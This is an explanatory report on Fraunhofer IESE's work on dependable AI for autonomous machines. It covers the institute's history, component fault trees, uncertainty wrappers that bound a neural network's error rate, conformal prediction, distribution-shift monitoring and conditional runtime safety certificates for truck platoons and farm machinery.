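# Fraunhofer IESE: dependable AI and safety assurance for autonomous systems

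## What is Fraunhofer IESE, and how did it come to AI safety?

The Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) is an applied-research institute in Kaiserslautern, in south-western Germany. Its researchers develop methods for building software and software-driven machines, and companies and public bodies pay for help in using them. Some of this work is in safety engineering, which means showing, before a car or a factory robot goes into service, that the risk of it hurting someone is acceptably low. Since about 2018, the institute has been extending its safety work to machines whose behaviour depends partly on machine learning, under the names "Safe AI" and "Dependable AI". This work is concerned with engineering failures, such as a neural network overlooking a pedestrian, rather than with AI systems that have aims of their own.

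Dieter Rombach opened the institute on 14 February 1996 with 14 employees. It had 67 by the end of that year, according to Fraunhofer IESE's 30th-anniversary chronicle. In October 1999 the senate of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, Germany's large organisation for applied research, made it a permanent member. Peter Liggesmeyer joined Rombach as second director in 2004 and took over from him on 20 January 2015. Liggesmeyer has shared the job with Jörg Dörr since 1 November 2025, Fraunhofer IESE announced. Dörr is scientific director, responsible for efficiency, and Liggesmeyer remains managing director. Fraunhofer IESE's job advertisement *TAKE THE INITIATIVE* puts the staff at about 250. Fraunhofer IESE (2025) expects to complete an extension at the end of 2027 that will cost around €24 million and add more than a third to the floor space.

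Under a funding model that dates from 1973, the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft earns about two thirds of its income from contracts with industry and from specific government projects. The federal and state governments provide the remaining third as basic funding, in a ratio of nine to one. Industry brought in €867 million of a total of about €3.6 billion in 2024, according to the *Jahresbericht / Annual Report 2025* of Fraunhofer IOF, a sister institute. These figures are for the whole organisation, and IESE's own mix may differ. IESE sells consulting, training and software based on the same ideas its researchers publish. Its web pages are therefore good evidence of what it does and intends but poor evidence that a method works, and readers need the papers to judge that.

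### The turn to AI

Fraunhofer IESE worked on safety before it worked on AI, which arrived later as a new kind of component in machines its engineers were already analysing. Liggesmeyer had set up a competence centre for safety analysis and risk management at Siemens in the 1990s, according to Fraunhofer IESE's profile *Director Prof. Dr.-Ing. habil. Peter Liggesmeyer*. Fraunhofer IESE's chronicle lists work on model-based safety in 2014, in the German project SPES_XT and the European project CRYSTAL. In model-based safety work, engineers keep the safety analysis in the same formal model as the system's design, instead of in separate documents that become inconsistent with the design.

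Autonomous driving became a focus of the institute in 2017. Its motto for 2018 was "Safe AI", because it saw the safety of AI becoming harder to assure. An "Autonomous Systems" research programme followed in 2019, and in 2020 "Dependable AI" became one of four focus topics, alongside digital ecosystems, digital twins and the modernisation of old systems. From 2018 to 2023, Liggesmeyer also chaired the governing council of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a partnership between the University of York and the Lloyd's Register Foundation.

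Fraunhofer IESE's institute flyer and chronicle present Dependable AI as a focus topic. It is not a department, and there is no sign that it ever was one. The people who do the work belong to Dependable Systems, one of the institute's three divisions, which is headed by Daniel Schneider and has four departments. Data Science deals with AI and with assuring its safety, Safety Engineering deals with functional and operational safety, and the other two handle security and digital health. Before that, the safety tools came from a department called Embedded Systems Quality Assurance, according to Fraunhofer IESE's *The History of safeTbox and the safeTbox Team*. Fraunhofer IESE's *SAFE AI* describes the same service as the Dependable AI page in almost the same words, so the two labels do not stand for separate programmes.

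The institute's emphasis may be shifting. Its 2026 home page, *The Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering IESE*, promotes AI-supported software engineering, which means using AI to build software more efficiently. The institute's separate work on making AI safe is not the first thing a visitor sees, but that doesn't show the work has shrunk.

### Hazards, functional safety and the assurance case

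A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. For example, a car that brakes hard with nothing in front of it may be hit from behind on a busy motorway, though not on an empty road. Functional safety is the absence of unacceptable risk caused by malfunctions of electrical, electronic or software systems.

Car makers look for hazards in a fixed order, and the functions described in Fraunhofer IESE's *safety modeling tool safeTbox* follow it closely. The analyst takes one function, such as braking, and goes through a list of guide words. "Omission" means that the car fails to brake, and "commission" means that it brakes when it should not. If the effect is dangerous, the analyst records a hazard and combines it with driving situations, such as driving on a motorway at over 100 km/h. For each combination, the analyst judges how often the situation arises, how severe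 the harm would be and how well the people involved could still control it. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets how strict the development must be under ISO 26262, the industry's functional-safety standard. The analyst also writes a safety goal, for instance that the car must not brake hard without cause.

Engineers then use an assurance case to show that the finished car meets the goal. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property; when that property is safety, it is also called a safety case. Engineers split the top claim into smaller claims, and split those again, until each one rests on something a reviewer can check, such as a test report or a calculation. The argument is needed because test reports alone don't show why those tests are enough.

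### Component fault trees

Much of the classical evidence comes from fault trees. A fault tree starts from one unwanted event, such as the loss of all sensor data, and works back to its causes. Gates connect the causes. An OR gate passes on a failure if at least one of its inputs has failed, and an AND gate does so only if all of them have. The basic events, which the analyst does not break down further, are at the bottom of the tree.

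Classic fault trees are hard to maintain because they follow the routes that failures take rather than the layout of the machine. An engineer who replaces one part has to look for it in every tree. *A New Component Concept for Fault Trees* (Kaiser, Liggesmeyer and Mackel, 2004) proposed dividing the tree by component instead. Each component gets a small fault tree with input and output ports, and the engineer connects the ports to model the whole system. Mathematically, each small tree is a logical function from its input ports and internal events to its output ports. Liggesmeyer still held a chair in Potsdam when the three presented the idea at a workshop in 2003, and he moved to IESE the following year.

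An invented example shows the steps. Two redundant sensors feed one controller, and both draw current from the same power supply.

1. For each component the analyst writes down the failures that are visible at its output, which *Verification of Component Fault Trees Using Error Effect Simulations* (2021) defines as output failure modes. For the supply this is "no power", for a sensor "no signal".
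2. Input failure modes come next, the failures that reach a component from outside. A sensor has one, "no power".
3. Inside the sensor the analyst adds a basic event, a defect of the sensor itself, and joins it to the missing power with an OR gate, since either of them silences the sensor. One such model serves for both sensors.
4. In the controller an AND gate joins the two "no signal" inputs, because one working sensor is enough.
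5. Software follows the connections back from the unwanted event and strips out the ports. What remains is an ordinary fault tree, which existing algorithms can evaluate.

Let A and B be the defects of the two sensors and P the failure of the supply. The controller then loses all data if

(A or P) and (B or P), which equals (A and B) or P.

If each sensor fails with probability 0.001 and the power supply with probability 0.00001, all independently, then both sensors fail together with probability 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001. Adding the supply's failure probability gives a total of about 0.000011 (the overlap is negligible), and the supply accounts for ten elevenths of it. Making the sensors ten times as reliable would reduce the total only to about 0.00001, so the money is better spent on the power supply.

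In this example, the method gives a misleading result if an analyst puts the supply inside the sensor model and then copies the model. *Combination of component fault trees and Markov chains* (2021) explains that each component has its own namespace, so the same label in two components does not stand for the same event. The calculation therefore treats the one real supply as two independent ones and gives (0.001 + 0.00001)², or about 0.000001, which is roughly eleven times too low. Höfig, Joanni and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Reliability and Safety*, warn against this kind of simple doubling without a precise search for common causes.

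Their paper, by engineers at Siemens and Bosch, is also the most useful account of how the method performs on real systems. They compared classic and component fault trees on two anonymised industrial designs. The first, a display that combines sensor and GPS data, had three unwanted events at system level. The classic trees for total and partial loss of position data were identical except for one gate, so every change meant doing much of the same work twice. In the component version, partial loss appeared only in the processing component, and a change to the channel interface did not affect it. The second design had two channels that could replace each other through a cross link. The classic tree for this design was hard to get right, while in the component trees nearly all the difficulty was in one part, the switch.

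Höfig and colleagues concede that it is hard to prove one modelling technique better than another, and they measured neither working time nor errors. They also report that authorities still expect classic fault trees, and that the one the software generated from the component model was logically correct but hard to read. Höfig had published on component fault trees with IESE researchers before, so this assessment is not fully independent. Uptake elsewhere looks cautious too. Ansys' *Component Fault Trees (CFT)* describes the technique as a beta feature of the commercial tool medini analyze, with calculations that are not yet fully qualified.

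IESE's own tool for safety analysis is safeTbox. It descends from UWG, Liggesmeyer's fault-tree program, and from a successor developed with Siemens; the current line began in 2013. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *safeTbox*, it extends Enterprise Architect, a commercial modelling program, and is meant to replace the Word and Excel files in which many firms still keep their safety analyses. The tool computes the ASIL once the analyst has entered the ratings. When an engineer adds a port to a component, the tool also adds it to the linked fault tree. Since version 3.0 it can calculate common-cause failures, the problem in the example above. People still have to judge which failures are possible, how severe they are, and whether two components in the diagram depend on the same cable.

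### Why a learned model does not fit

A fault tree requires a definition of correct behaviour. For example, "no signal" counts as a failure because the specification requires a signal. No one can write a complete specification for a network that recognises pedestrians, so developers supply examples instead. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dependable AI* argues that established methods reach their limits mainly because the requirements often cannot be complete, yet the system has to work in an almost unlimited range of situations.

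The method also depends on finding a fault, and there may not be one. The camera, cable, processor and program can all work as designed while the neural network fails to detect a cyclist against a low sun. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency. The car industry treats it separately, as part of the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), because functional safety covers only malfunctions.

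An analyst can still draw the network as a component with the output failure mode "pedestrian missed", but the diagram will contain only one basic event, whose probability changes with the light, the weather and the street. That event is hard to break down further because people generally cannot understand the inner structure of a neural network. Redundancy also loses much of its value. A second copy of the same network gives the same wrong answer to the same image, and two different networks trained on the same data may share blind spots. Like the shared power supply in the example, the training data can be a common cause of failure, with an unknown failure rate.

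Fault trees are still useful for the rest of the machine, because parts such as brakes and cables fail in the same ways as before. For the learned component, Fraunhofer IESE proposes further measures. A safety supervisor is a layer around the AI that overrides its decision if that decision would lead to dangerous behaviour. An uncertainty wrapper estimates how uncertain the component is in the current situation, and dynamic risk management monitors the risk while the system operates. A supplier can also deliver a component with a Digital Dependability Identity, a uniform record of the specifications relevant to its dependability. The overall safety argument is still made in an assurance case, but it needs different evidence than before, for example that the data sufficiently cover the conditions in which the system will work.

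### Fraunhofer IKS in Munich

The Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS) in Munich works on much the same problem as IESE, and its director, Mario Trapp, came from IESE. He joined the Kaiserslautern institute in 2005 and headed its Embedded Systems division from 2009 to 2017, according to the IKS profile *Prof. Dr.-Ing. habil. Mario Trapp*. On 1 January 2018 he became acting director of IKS, then called Fraunhofer ESK, and in May 2019 the post became permanent. He also contributed to the methods described above. Domis and Trapp (2009), in *Component-based abstraction in fault tree analysis*, extended fault trees with a hierarchy of components so that safety analysis could proceed alongside software design.

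A line of research visibly moved with Trapp, who has also been a professor at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) since 2022. TUM's page *Prof. Dr. Mario Trapp* describes this research as model-based safety engineering combined with self-adaptive software, which adjusts itself as conditions change. IKS calls the aim resilience, which means getting the most use out of a system while keeping it safe in uncertain and changing surroundings. The tools and much of the expertise stayed at IESE. safeTbox is still an IESE product, and Schneider, whom the author notes to Embedded Software Engineering's *Safety and Security* list as a department head interested in certification at runtime, now leads the institute's Dependable Systems division.

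The two institutes now work on overlapping subjects, but IESE's range is broader. IKS has made safe AI its main business. According to Fraunhofer's profile of IKS for the transport industry, it offers continuous safety assurance of AI driving functions, in which engineers build a safety case, monitor its assumptions once the cars are on the road, and use the data to update the case. When IKS opened its new building in Garching in October 2026, guests saw demonstrations of the dependable use of AI agents, the safe detection of people and objects, and quantum computing (Fraunhofer IKS, 2026). IESE remains a general software-engineering institute. Fraunhofer's transport-industry profile of IESE lists Dependable AI alongside virtual validation and digital services for towns and villages, and the institute's customers come from farming, health and defence as well as the car industry.

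## How does IESE estimate when a machine-learning output may be wrong?

Michael Kläs and his colleagues at IESE estimate a neural network's error rate separately for each kind of situation, instead of looking for a single failure probability to put into a fault tree. Their tool, the uncertainty wrapper, is a layer of software around a trained model. It leaves the model unchanged and adds to each output an upper bound on the probability that the output is wrong. The machine can then react, for instance by slowing down when the bound is high.

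### Three sources of uncertainty

*Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI* (Kläs, 2018) sorts the causes of wrong outputs into three groups. Model fit covers the errors that occur even under good conditions, because the network is too simple or learned from too few examples. Ordinary testing measures these errors. Input quality covers the additional errors caused by rain, glare or a dirty lens. Scope compliance concerns whether the model is used in the conditions engineers built and tested it for. A network tested only on German signs is outside its scope on an American road, and its German test results don't indicate its error rate there.

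A car can also leave the scope within a single country if the traffic signs change. In 2017 Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 signs, which left any network trained on images from 2016 partly out of date. Kläs calls this concept drift and considers it unavoidable in the long run, since test data always come from the past.

### Why the network's own score is not enough

Most networks give a score with each answer, such as 0.98 for "speed limit 50". *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) points out that such scores are mostly not real probabilities, so 0.98 does not necessarily mean a 2% chance of error. The scores also derive from the training data, which tends to make them overconfident. Engineers can correct them afterwards against fresh data, but Kläs describes a second problem that this does not fix. Training tends to discard information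 about an image's resolution because it does not help the network decide which sign the image shows, yet low resolution is a good reason to expect an error. Other useful facts, such as the reading of a rain sensor or the car's GPS position, never reach the network.

More elaborate ways to get an estimate from the model itself include deep ensembles, in which several networks are trained for the same task and their disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, object that ensembles need a lot of computing power and generally lack statistical guarantees. The wrapper therefore leaves the network to recognise the sign and uses a separate, much simpler model to estimate how often the network is wrong in such conditions.

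### From a rain sensor to an error bound

*Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) introduced the method and its mathematics. Engineers first choose quality factors, which are conditions that a person can understand and that probably affect the error rate, such as rain, darkness, motion blur or distance. Each factor must be measurable during operation. For example, a sensor can measure rain, or another network can be trained to detect it in the image.

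The engineers then run the model on labelled data, record whether each output was right, and use an algorithm to grow a decision tree. The tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions, for example whether a pedestrian is more than 15.5 metres away. At each point the algorithm picks the question that best separates right outputs from wrong ones. The tree's end points, called leaves, are groups of inputs with similar error rates. A safety expert can read the whole tree and object to a question that makes no sense.

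Error rates counted on this first set of data would be too flattering, because the algorithm chose its questions to fit exactly these cases. So the engineers send a second set, the calibration data, through the finished tree and count again. If k of the n cases in a leaf are wrong, k/n is the best guess at the error rate, but the true rate may be higher. The wrapper reports an upper bound u at a chosen confidence level CL. One standard choice is the exact binomial bound, the value of u that solves

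Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(n, i) · uⁱ · (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 1 − CL,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i cases out of n. If the true error rate were as high as u, a sample with k errors or fewer would turn up with a probability of only 1 − CL. When the leaf contains no errors at all, the equation shrinks to (1 − u)ⁿ = 1 − CL, which gives

u = 1 − (1 − CL)^(1/n).

With no errors in 1,000 cases and a confidence level of 99.9%, the bound is 1 − 0.001^(1/1000), or about 0.69%. With 10,000 cases it is about 0.07%. At this confidence level, the bound for an error-free leaf with n cases is roughly 6.9/n. A claim of at most one error in a million outputs would therefore require about 6.9 million error-free cases in that one leaf, and nobody has that much data for rare conditions.

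Another part of the wrapper estimates the probability that the model is outside its scope. The simplest version checks a boundary, such as whether the GPS position is in Germany. Nobody can collect representative data for all the places where a model was never meant to work, and Kläs and Sembach therefore assume the worst, namely that outputs outside the scope are never correct. The rule for combining the two estimates follows from this assumption by elementary probability. Let s be the probability of being outside the scope. The output is correct only if the model is inside its scope and also right there, so

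total uncertainty = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − u).

If s is 1% and u is 2.1%, the total is about 3.1%. If s is 100%, the total is also 100%, no matter how clear the image is.

*Handling Uncertainty in Collaborative Embedded Systems Engineering* (Bandyszak, Jöckel and colleagues, 2021) describes three cases in which a network has just reported a 50 km/h sign. The uncertainty is extremely high in New York, low on a dry German road and moderate on a wet German road. Gerber and colleagues put the bounds at 100%, 0.3% and 2.1%. A poster by Kläs and Jöckel, *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, gives 0.2% and 1.7% for the two German cases, so these numbers are best taken as illustrations.

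### What the bound assumes

The bound applies to a leaf's average, so a sign half covered by a sticker on a clear day gets the clear-day figure unless stickers are a quality factor. The confidence level also applies to one leaf at a time. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) uses a tree with up to eight levels of questions, which permits up to 256 leaves. If each bound has a 0.1% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one of 256 is too low is about 23%.

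More depends on the calibration data, which have to represent the conditions of use and consist of independent cases. If engineers calibrate the "dry, daylight" leaf on motorway images and the car then drives through villages where hedges hide half the signs, the bound is still correct for motorways, but the car has no valid bound for the villages. The wrapper's output doesn't show this unless the scope check covers the type of road. Kläs lists sampling methods that produce representative data, such as simple random or stratified sampling, and warns that a biased selection falsifies the statistics.

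Even a representative sample contains little fog at night, when errors are likely to be frequent. IESE's researchers often fill such gaps by adding artificial rain, dirt or blur to real images, in proportions taken from weather records. This saves much filming, but the bound then depends on artificial rain causing errors about as often as real rain does. The data also need labels for the quality problems. According to Kläs, existing data-quality standards offer limited help with this because they mostly adopt a human decision-maker's perspective and cover structured data such as tables, not images or video.

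### Pedestrians and the problem of hard boundaries

Because a decision tree sorts inputs into separate groups, a tiny change in an input can move it to another group. In an example from the conference slides of Gerber and colleagues, the estimated uncertainty is 16% for a pedestrian 11.450 metres away and 43% for one a millimetre further away. This jump is not a statistical error, but a car that brakes according to the estimate might behave erratically.

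The three researchers tested five ways of smoothing the steps. They used CARLA, a driving simulator, to produce images of pedestrians up to 25 metres away in a town, with weather drawn from ten years of German records, and ran an existing detector, YOLOv3, on the images. They used about 1.2 million cases to grow the trees, 402,040 to calibrate them at 99.99% confidence and 400,884 to evaluate them. They scored the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of an error and the actual result (1 for an error, 0 for a correct output), so lower is better. The detector was wrong in roughly 28% of cases, so an estimator that always gave this rate would score about 0.203.

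The ordinary decision tree scored 0.122, a clear improvement on that. A random forest, which averages many trees, was slightly better at 0.119, and the other four methods were worse, at 0.136 to 0.163. Gerber and colleagues also split the score into parts and found that the smoothed methods were far more overconfident than the ordinary tree, whose overconfidence was close to zero. They concluded that smoothing is a trade-off and recommended no single method.

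Some of that contrast may come from how the score is split. The split compares cases that received the same estimate, but a smoothed method gives almost every case a different estimate. In a group of one, the observed error rate can only be 0 or 1, so nearly any estimate looks badly calibrated. For two of the smoothed methods, failure to tell good cases from bad made up almost none of the score. That implies near-perfect separation, which is hard to believe of estimates based on weather and distance. The overall Brier scores do not have this problem, and the plain tree does well on them.

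### Ten looks at the same sign

A car approaching a traffic sign photographs it many times, so combining the network's answers should reduce errors. Groß and colleagues tested this on 1,307 image series from a German traffic-sign benchmark, adding nine kinds of artificial defect, including haze and a steamed-up lens. On sequences of ten images, the network misread 7.89% of single images. A majority vote over all images so far reduced the error rate to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth image.

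The uncertainty of the voted answer is less obvious. If the errors were independent, one could multiply the uncertainties, and five images at 8% each would give about three in a million. But the same dirt on the lens affects every image, so errors tend to occur together. Using the lowest uncertainty in the series favours estimates that happen to be too optimistic, while using the highest loses most of the benefit of voting.

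The researchers instead extended the wrapper with four further factors for the decision tree: the share of images that agree with the voted answer, the number of images so far, the number of different answers, and the summed certainty of the images that agree. They calibrated the new tree at 99.9% confidence, with at least 200 cases in each leaf. (A leaf with exactly 200 cases cannot get below a bound of 3.4%, even with no errors.)

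| Method | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single images, ordinary wrapper | 0.0661 | 0.000007 |
| Vote, uncertainty of the latest image | 0.0498 | 0.000039 |
| Vote, product of uncertainties | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Vote, lowest uncertainty | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Vote, highest uncertainty | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Vote, time-series wrapper | 0.0356 | 0.0 |

The new wrapper could bound the uncertainty at 0.72% for 65.9% of all cases. The ordinary wrapper's lowest-uncertainty group had just over half as many cases and more than twice the uncertainty. Two of the four factors, the share of agreeing images and the summed certainty, were enough to reach the best score.

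### Blood cells

In the medical study, Jöckel and colleagues worked with the Fraunhofer institute IZI in Leipzig on flow cytometry, in which a machine sends stained cells past lasers one by one and records the light they give off. Specialists usually sort the cells by hand on two-dimensional plots. The team had samples from 100 healthy donors, each with about 65,000 recorded events. It trained four small networks to recognise lymphocytes (a group of white blood cells) and three of their subtypes, and put a wrapper around each.

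Rain and blur don't apply to cell data, so the team devised new quality factors, such as how densely other events cluster around the one being classified. These factors helped with the cell types the network recognised least well. For natural killer cells, the best version lowered the Brier score from 0.0051 to 0.0043. For B cells, which the network already recognised almost perfectly, there was almost no room for improvement.

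Doctors care more about the proportion of each cell type than about any single cell, and the wrapper's uncertainty estimates can be added up to give a range for the number of cells of each type. The lower limit for lymphocytes is the sum of the certainties of the events the network labelled as lymphocytes. The upper limit is the number of those events plus the sum of the uncertainties of all other events. For example, if the network labels 300 of 1,000 events as lymphocytes with 1% uncertainty each, and the other 700 as something else with 2% uncertainty each, the range is 297 to 314 lymphocytes.

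Samples with wide ranges did tend to have a problem. In one, the network was right and the hand sorting was wrong. In another, the chosen stains could not separate two cell types, so the laboratory would have needed a new sample or different stains. In a third, sample 18, the network was wrong, and the range was too narrow to include the true value.

The researchers think this failure may have occurred because the binomial formula assumes independent events. Their calibration set had 2.3 million events from only 33 people, and events from one person's blood are not independent, so the bounds are tighter than the data justify. According to the researchers, getting enough independent data would take an unrealistic number of blood samples. The road-sign study has the same weakness in principle, because its roughly 110,000 calibration images come from 392 filmed signs, but its bounds held on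 a separate set of signs.

None of the three studies tested the whole wrapper. Groß and colleagues and the medical team left out the scope model because all their data fell within the intended scope. Gerber and colleagues compared only ways of estimating the effect of input quality.

### Conformal prediction

The best-known alternative with a statistical guarantee is conformal prediction, which also works around any trained model. It answers with a set of labels. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes the aim as sets that contain the truth with a probability the user chooses, such as 90%. In a common version, the engineer takes 1,000 calibration images and notes for each how poorly the network rated the correct label, for example 1 minus its score. The 901st smallest of these numbers becomes the threshold. For a new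 image, the method returns every label whose number is no higher than the threshold, perhaps "50 or 80". With α as the permitted share of misses, the guarantee is

P(true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

This probability is an average over all situations. If 95% of images are clear and the rest are foggy, the method meets the 90% target when its sets contain the truth for 92% of the clear images but only 52% of the foggy ones. The usual guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, so a particular predictor calibrated on little data may do worse. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a guarantee for the single predictor. The wrapper's bound applies to one leaf rather than all situations, and has a stated confidence for the calibration data actually used. Both methods need representative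 data. Conformal prediction assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that their order carries no information, and *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that conformal coverage may fail when the distribution shifts.

Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, compared the two methods and a network's built-in estimates. The wrapper gave the most reliable error probabilities for single answers, though they note that conformal prediction was not designed for this task. For sets of labels, combining the two methods worked best for adapting to the situation and maintaining coverage across conditions. A car that has to choose one speed needs a single answer and its error probability, but a short list of possible diagnoses may be more useful to a doctor.

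### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A GPS check catches a car in New York but not a German road that looks like nothing in the training data. For this, IESE works with SafeML, a method that Koorosh Aslansefat of the University of Hull and colleagues introduced. SafeML collects a batch of inputs during operation and measures how far their distribution lies from that of the training data. One of its measures is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance,

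D = max over x of |F_train(x) − F_op(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of values at or below x. If 30% of the training images but 75% of the latest ones are darker than some level, D is at least 0.45. When the distance exceeds a threshold, the system can call an operator.

The original method had no rule for choosing the threshold or the batch size. *Keep your Distance* (2022) proposed a systematic procedure for both. In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023) replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a number between 0 and 1. They made batches with a growing share of corrupted traffic-sign images, recorded the distance and error rate of each batch, and fitted a curve to the results. During operation, the curve turns a measured distance into an expected error rate. An engineer could then set a stricter limit near a school, or feed the number into an uncertainty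 wrapper as its scope estimate.

Collecting a batch of inputs takes time. On simulated driving data, the procedure of Farhad and colleagues needed 140 samples, compared with 120 for the older one. If traffic signs needed a similar number, a car that passes one sign a minute would drive for more than two hours before getting its first result. The curve also depends on which corruptions were used to build it. Measuring the distance between inputs cannot detect when a sign looks the same but its legal meaning has changed, which is one form of concept drift. *Q-SafeML* (2025), which extends the method to quantum machine learning, lists tuning the thresholds as a remaining challenge.

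### Industry, outside evidence and language models

In a project with IAV, an automotive engineering firm, IESE applied the wrapper to an existing AI component and trained IAV's staff in a series of workshops, according to Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates*. By the same account, a machine with an estimate for each situation need not always assume the worst case, so its normal function can stay available more often. The papers mention this benefit less. The account contains no measurements or description of what the component did, so it is evidence only that a company was interested enough to learn the method.

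The wrapper's developers took part in every test of it described above. In outside work that did not examine the wrapper, *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) compared families of uncertainty measures and argue that none is best for every purpose. When a model may decline to answer, the measure should match how the task penalises errors, but a different measure works best for spotting unfamiliar inputs. A good Brier score on pedestrians is therefore weak evidence about how well the same estimates would flag unfamiliar scenes.

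Wrappers would be harder to apply to language models. These models too are often over- or underconfident, as *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) reports, and a wrapper needs no access to a model's interior, so in principle one could be built around a chatbot. However, the IESE studies all concern outputs that are plainly right or wrong, such as the class of a sign. A paragraph of text can be accurate but unsupported by its source, or can answer an ambiguous question. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of methods for language models, treats correctness, grounding, faithfulness and underspecification as separate things to predict. An engineer would first have to decide which of these counts as the error, then find quality factors for prompts, comparable to rain and distance in sign recognition, and then collect calibration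 prompts that represent what users will ask.

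## How can machines check their own safety while operating?

An uncertainty wrapper estimates the error of one of a machine's own components, but combining machines from different companies raises a different problem. When a farmer hitches one company's baler to another company's tractor, the baler can control the tractor's speed and steering, although neither manufacturer has assessed that combination. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021) report in *WAP*, first presented in 2015, that the products then on the market worked only in fixed pairs that the manufacturers had analysed together beforehand. Terminals, positioning systems and sensors from other companies create so many combinations that nobody can analyse them all in advance.

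In *Runtime Certification*, the computer scientist John Rushby (2008) proposed postponing part of the certification until the parts of a system come together or are running. Certifiers would judge an explicit assurance case instead of compliance with a standard, and software could check some of the evidence during operation. Rushby focused mainly on single systems. In *Conditional safety certification of open adaptive systems*, Schneider and Trapp (2013) developed a version for groups of machines, called the Conditional Safety Certificate, or ConSert.

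### Certificates with conditions

A ConSert contains guarantees, demands and runtime evidence. A guarantee is a safety property that the machine provides, for example that its reported speed is wrong by at most 2 km/h. A demand is a property that it needs from a partner machine. Runtime evidence is any true-or-false check made during operation, such as whether a sensor is working properly. AND and OR gates connect the demands and evidence to each guarantee, as in a fault tree, but the top event is a success instead of a failure. Engineers rank the guarantees from best to worst, and the machine uses the best one whose conditions currently hold.

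Most of the safety work still happens during development. Engineers analyse the hazards, build the assurance case and leave open only what depends on the partner machine or the surroundings. Safety experts or an independent body then check the whole argument by hand, as they would for an ordinary certificate. When machines connect in the field, software evaluates the certificates, starting with the machines that don't depend on the others and ending with the one that runs the joint task.

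Two machines that are each safe alone are not necessarily safe together, so someone has to take responsibility for the combination. In the farming example, Schneider, Trapp and colleagues assume that the industry gives this responsibility to the manufacturer of the controlling application, here the baler. The manufacturer would have to prevent the tractor from moving off by itself while someone is standing near it. Close to houses, where bystanders are common, this requires level d of the agricultural safety standard ISO 25119, but elsewhere the lower level c is enough. A ConSert could therefore use the GPS position to permit full automation in remote fields with a tractor that only reaches level c. Near houses, the same pair would switch to a restricted mode without automatic steering or starting. The position check would also have to be safe, which the example assumes.

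### Two trucks and a failed sensor

Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, give a fuller example. A person drives the first of two trucks, and the second follows automatically at a short distance to save fuel. The hazard is a gap smaller than the safe distance, for which they use a formula from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye published in 2017:

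d = v_F·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_F + ρ·a)² / (2·b_F) − v_L² / (2·b_L)

Here v_F and v_L are the speeds of the follower and the leader, and ρ is the follower's reaction time. The follower may still be accelerating at rate a during that time, and then brakes at b_F or harder. The leader brakes at b_L at most. The first three terms give the follower's stopping distance, and the last is the leader's braking distance. A negative result counts as zero.

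The two trucks carry these certificates:

| Truck | Guarantee | Conditions, all required |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Speed error at most 2 km/h | Wheel-speed measurement healthy; speed calculation from the engine healthy |
| Leader | Speed error at most 4 km/h | Speed calculation from the engine healthy |
| Follower | Safe platooning, high quality (small gap) | Radio delay under 300 ms; own speed reading healthy; leader's speed error at most 2 km/h |
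| Follower | Safe platooning, medium quality | Radio delay under 300 ms; own speed reading healthy; leader's speed error at most 4 km/h |

If the leader's electronic stability program fails, and the wheel-speed measurement with it, the leader loses its first guarantee but keeps the second. The follower's high-quality guarantee then no longer holds, but its medium one does, so the follower drops back a little and the platoon continues. If the radio delay also rises above 300 ms, neither guarantee holds and the follower has to end the platooning.

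An example with invented numbers shows how much the fault widens the safe gap. Both trucks drive at 80 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, a possible acceleration of 1 m/s² and follower braking of at least 5 m/s². The leader's hardest braking is 9.81 m/s², the worst-case value that Reich and colleagues use as an illustration. The follower has to assume that the leader is slower than reported by the full permitted error. The safe gap is then about 39 metres with the 2 km/h guarantee and about 40 metres with the 4 km/h guarantee. The assumption about the leader's brakes matters much more. If the follower knew that this leader could not brake harder than 6 m/s², the gap could shrink to about 24 metres.

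The truck example comes from an industrial case study, but Reich and colleagues report no road trial.

### A robot and a generated monitor

In *Live in ConSerts* (2021), IESE researchers Schmidt, Reich and Sorokos present a generator that turns a ConSert into a monitoring program written in Rust. They tried it on a robot-assisted manufacturing task. Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, the introduction to an online guide from 2022, describes the process in detail. An engineer draws the ConSert in safeTbox, and the generator writes a short function for each guarantee. During operation, the monitor takes a majority vote over the last few readings, so one bad reading does not switch a guarantee on or off. In the guide's sample code, an unknown value counts as a failed condition.

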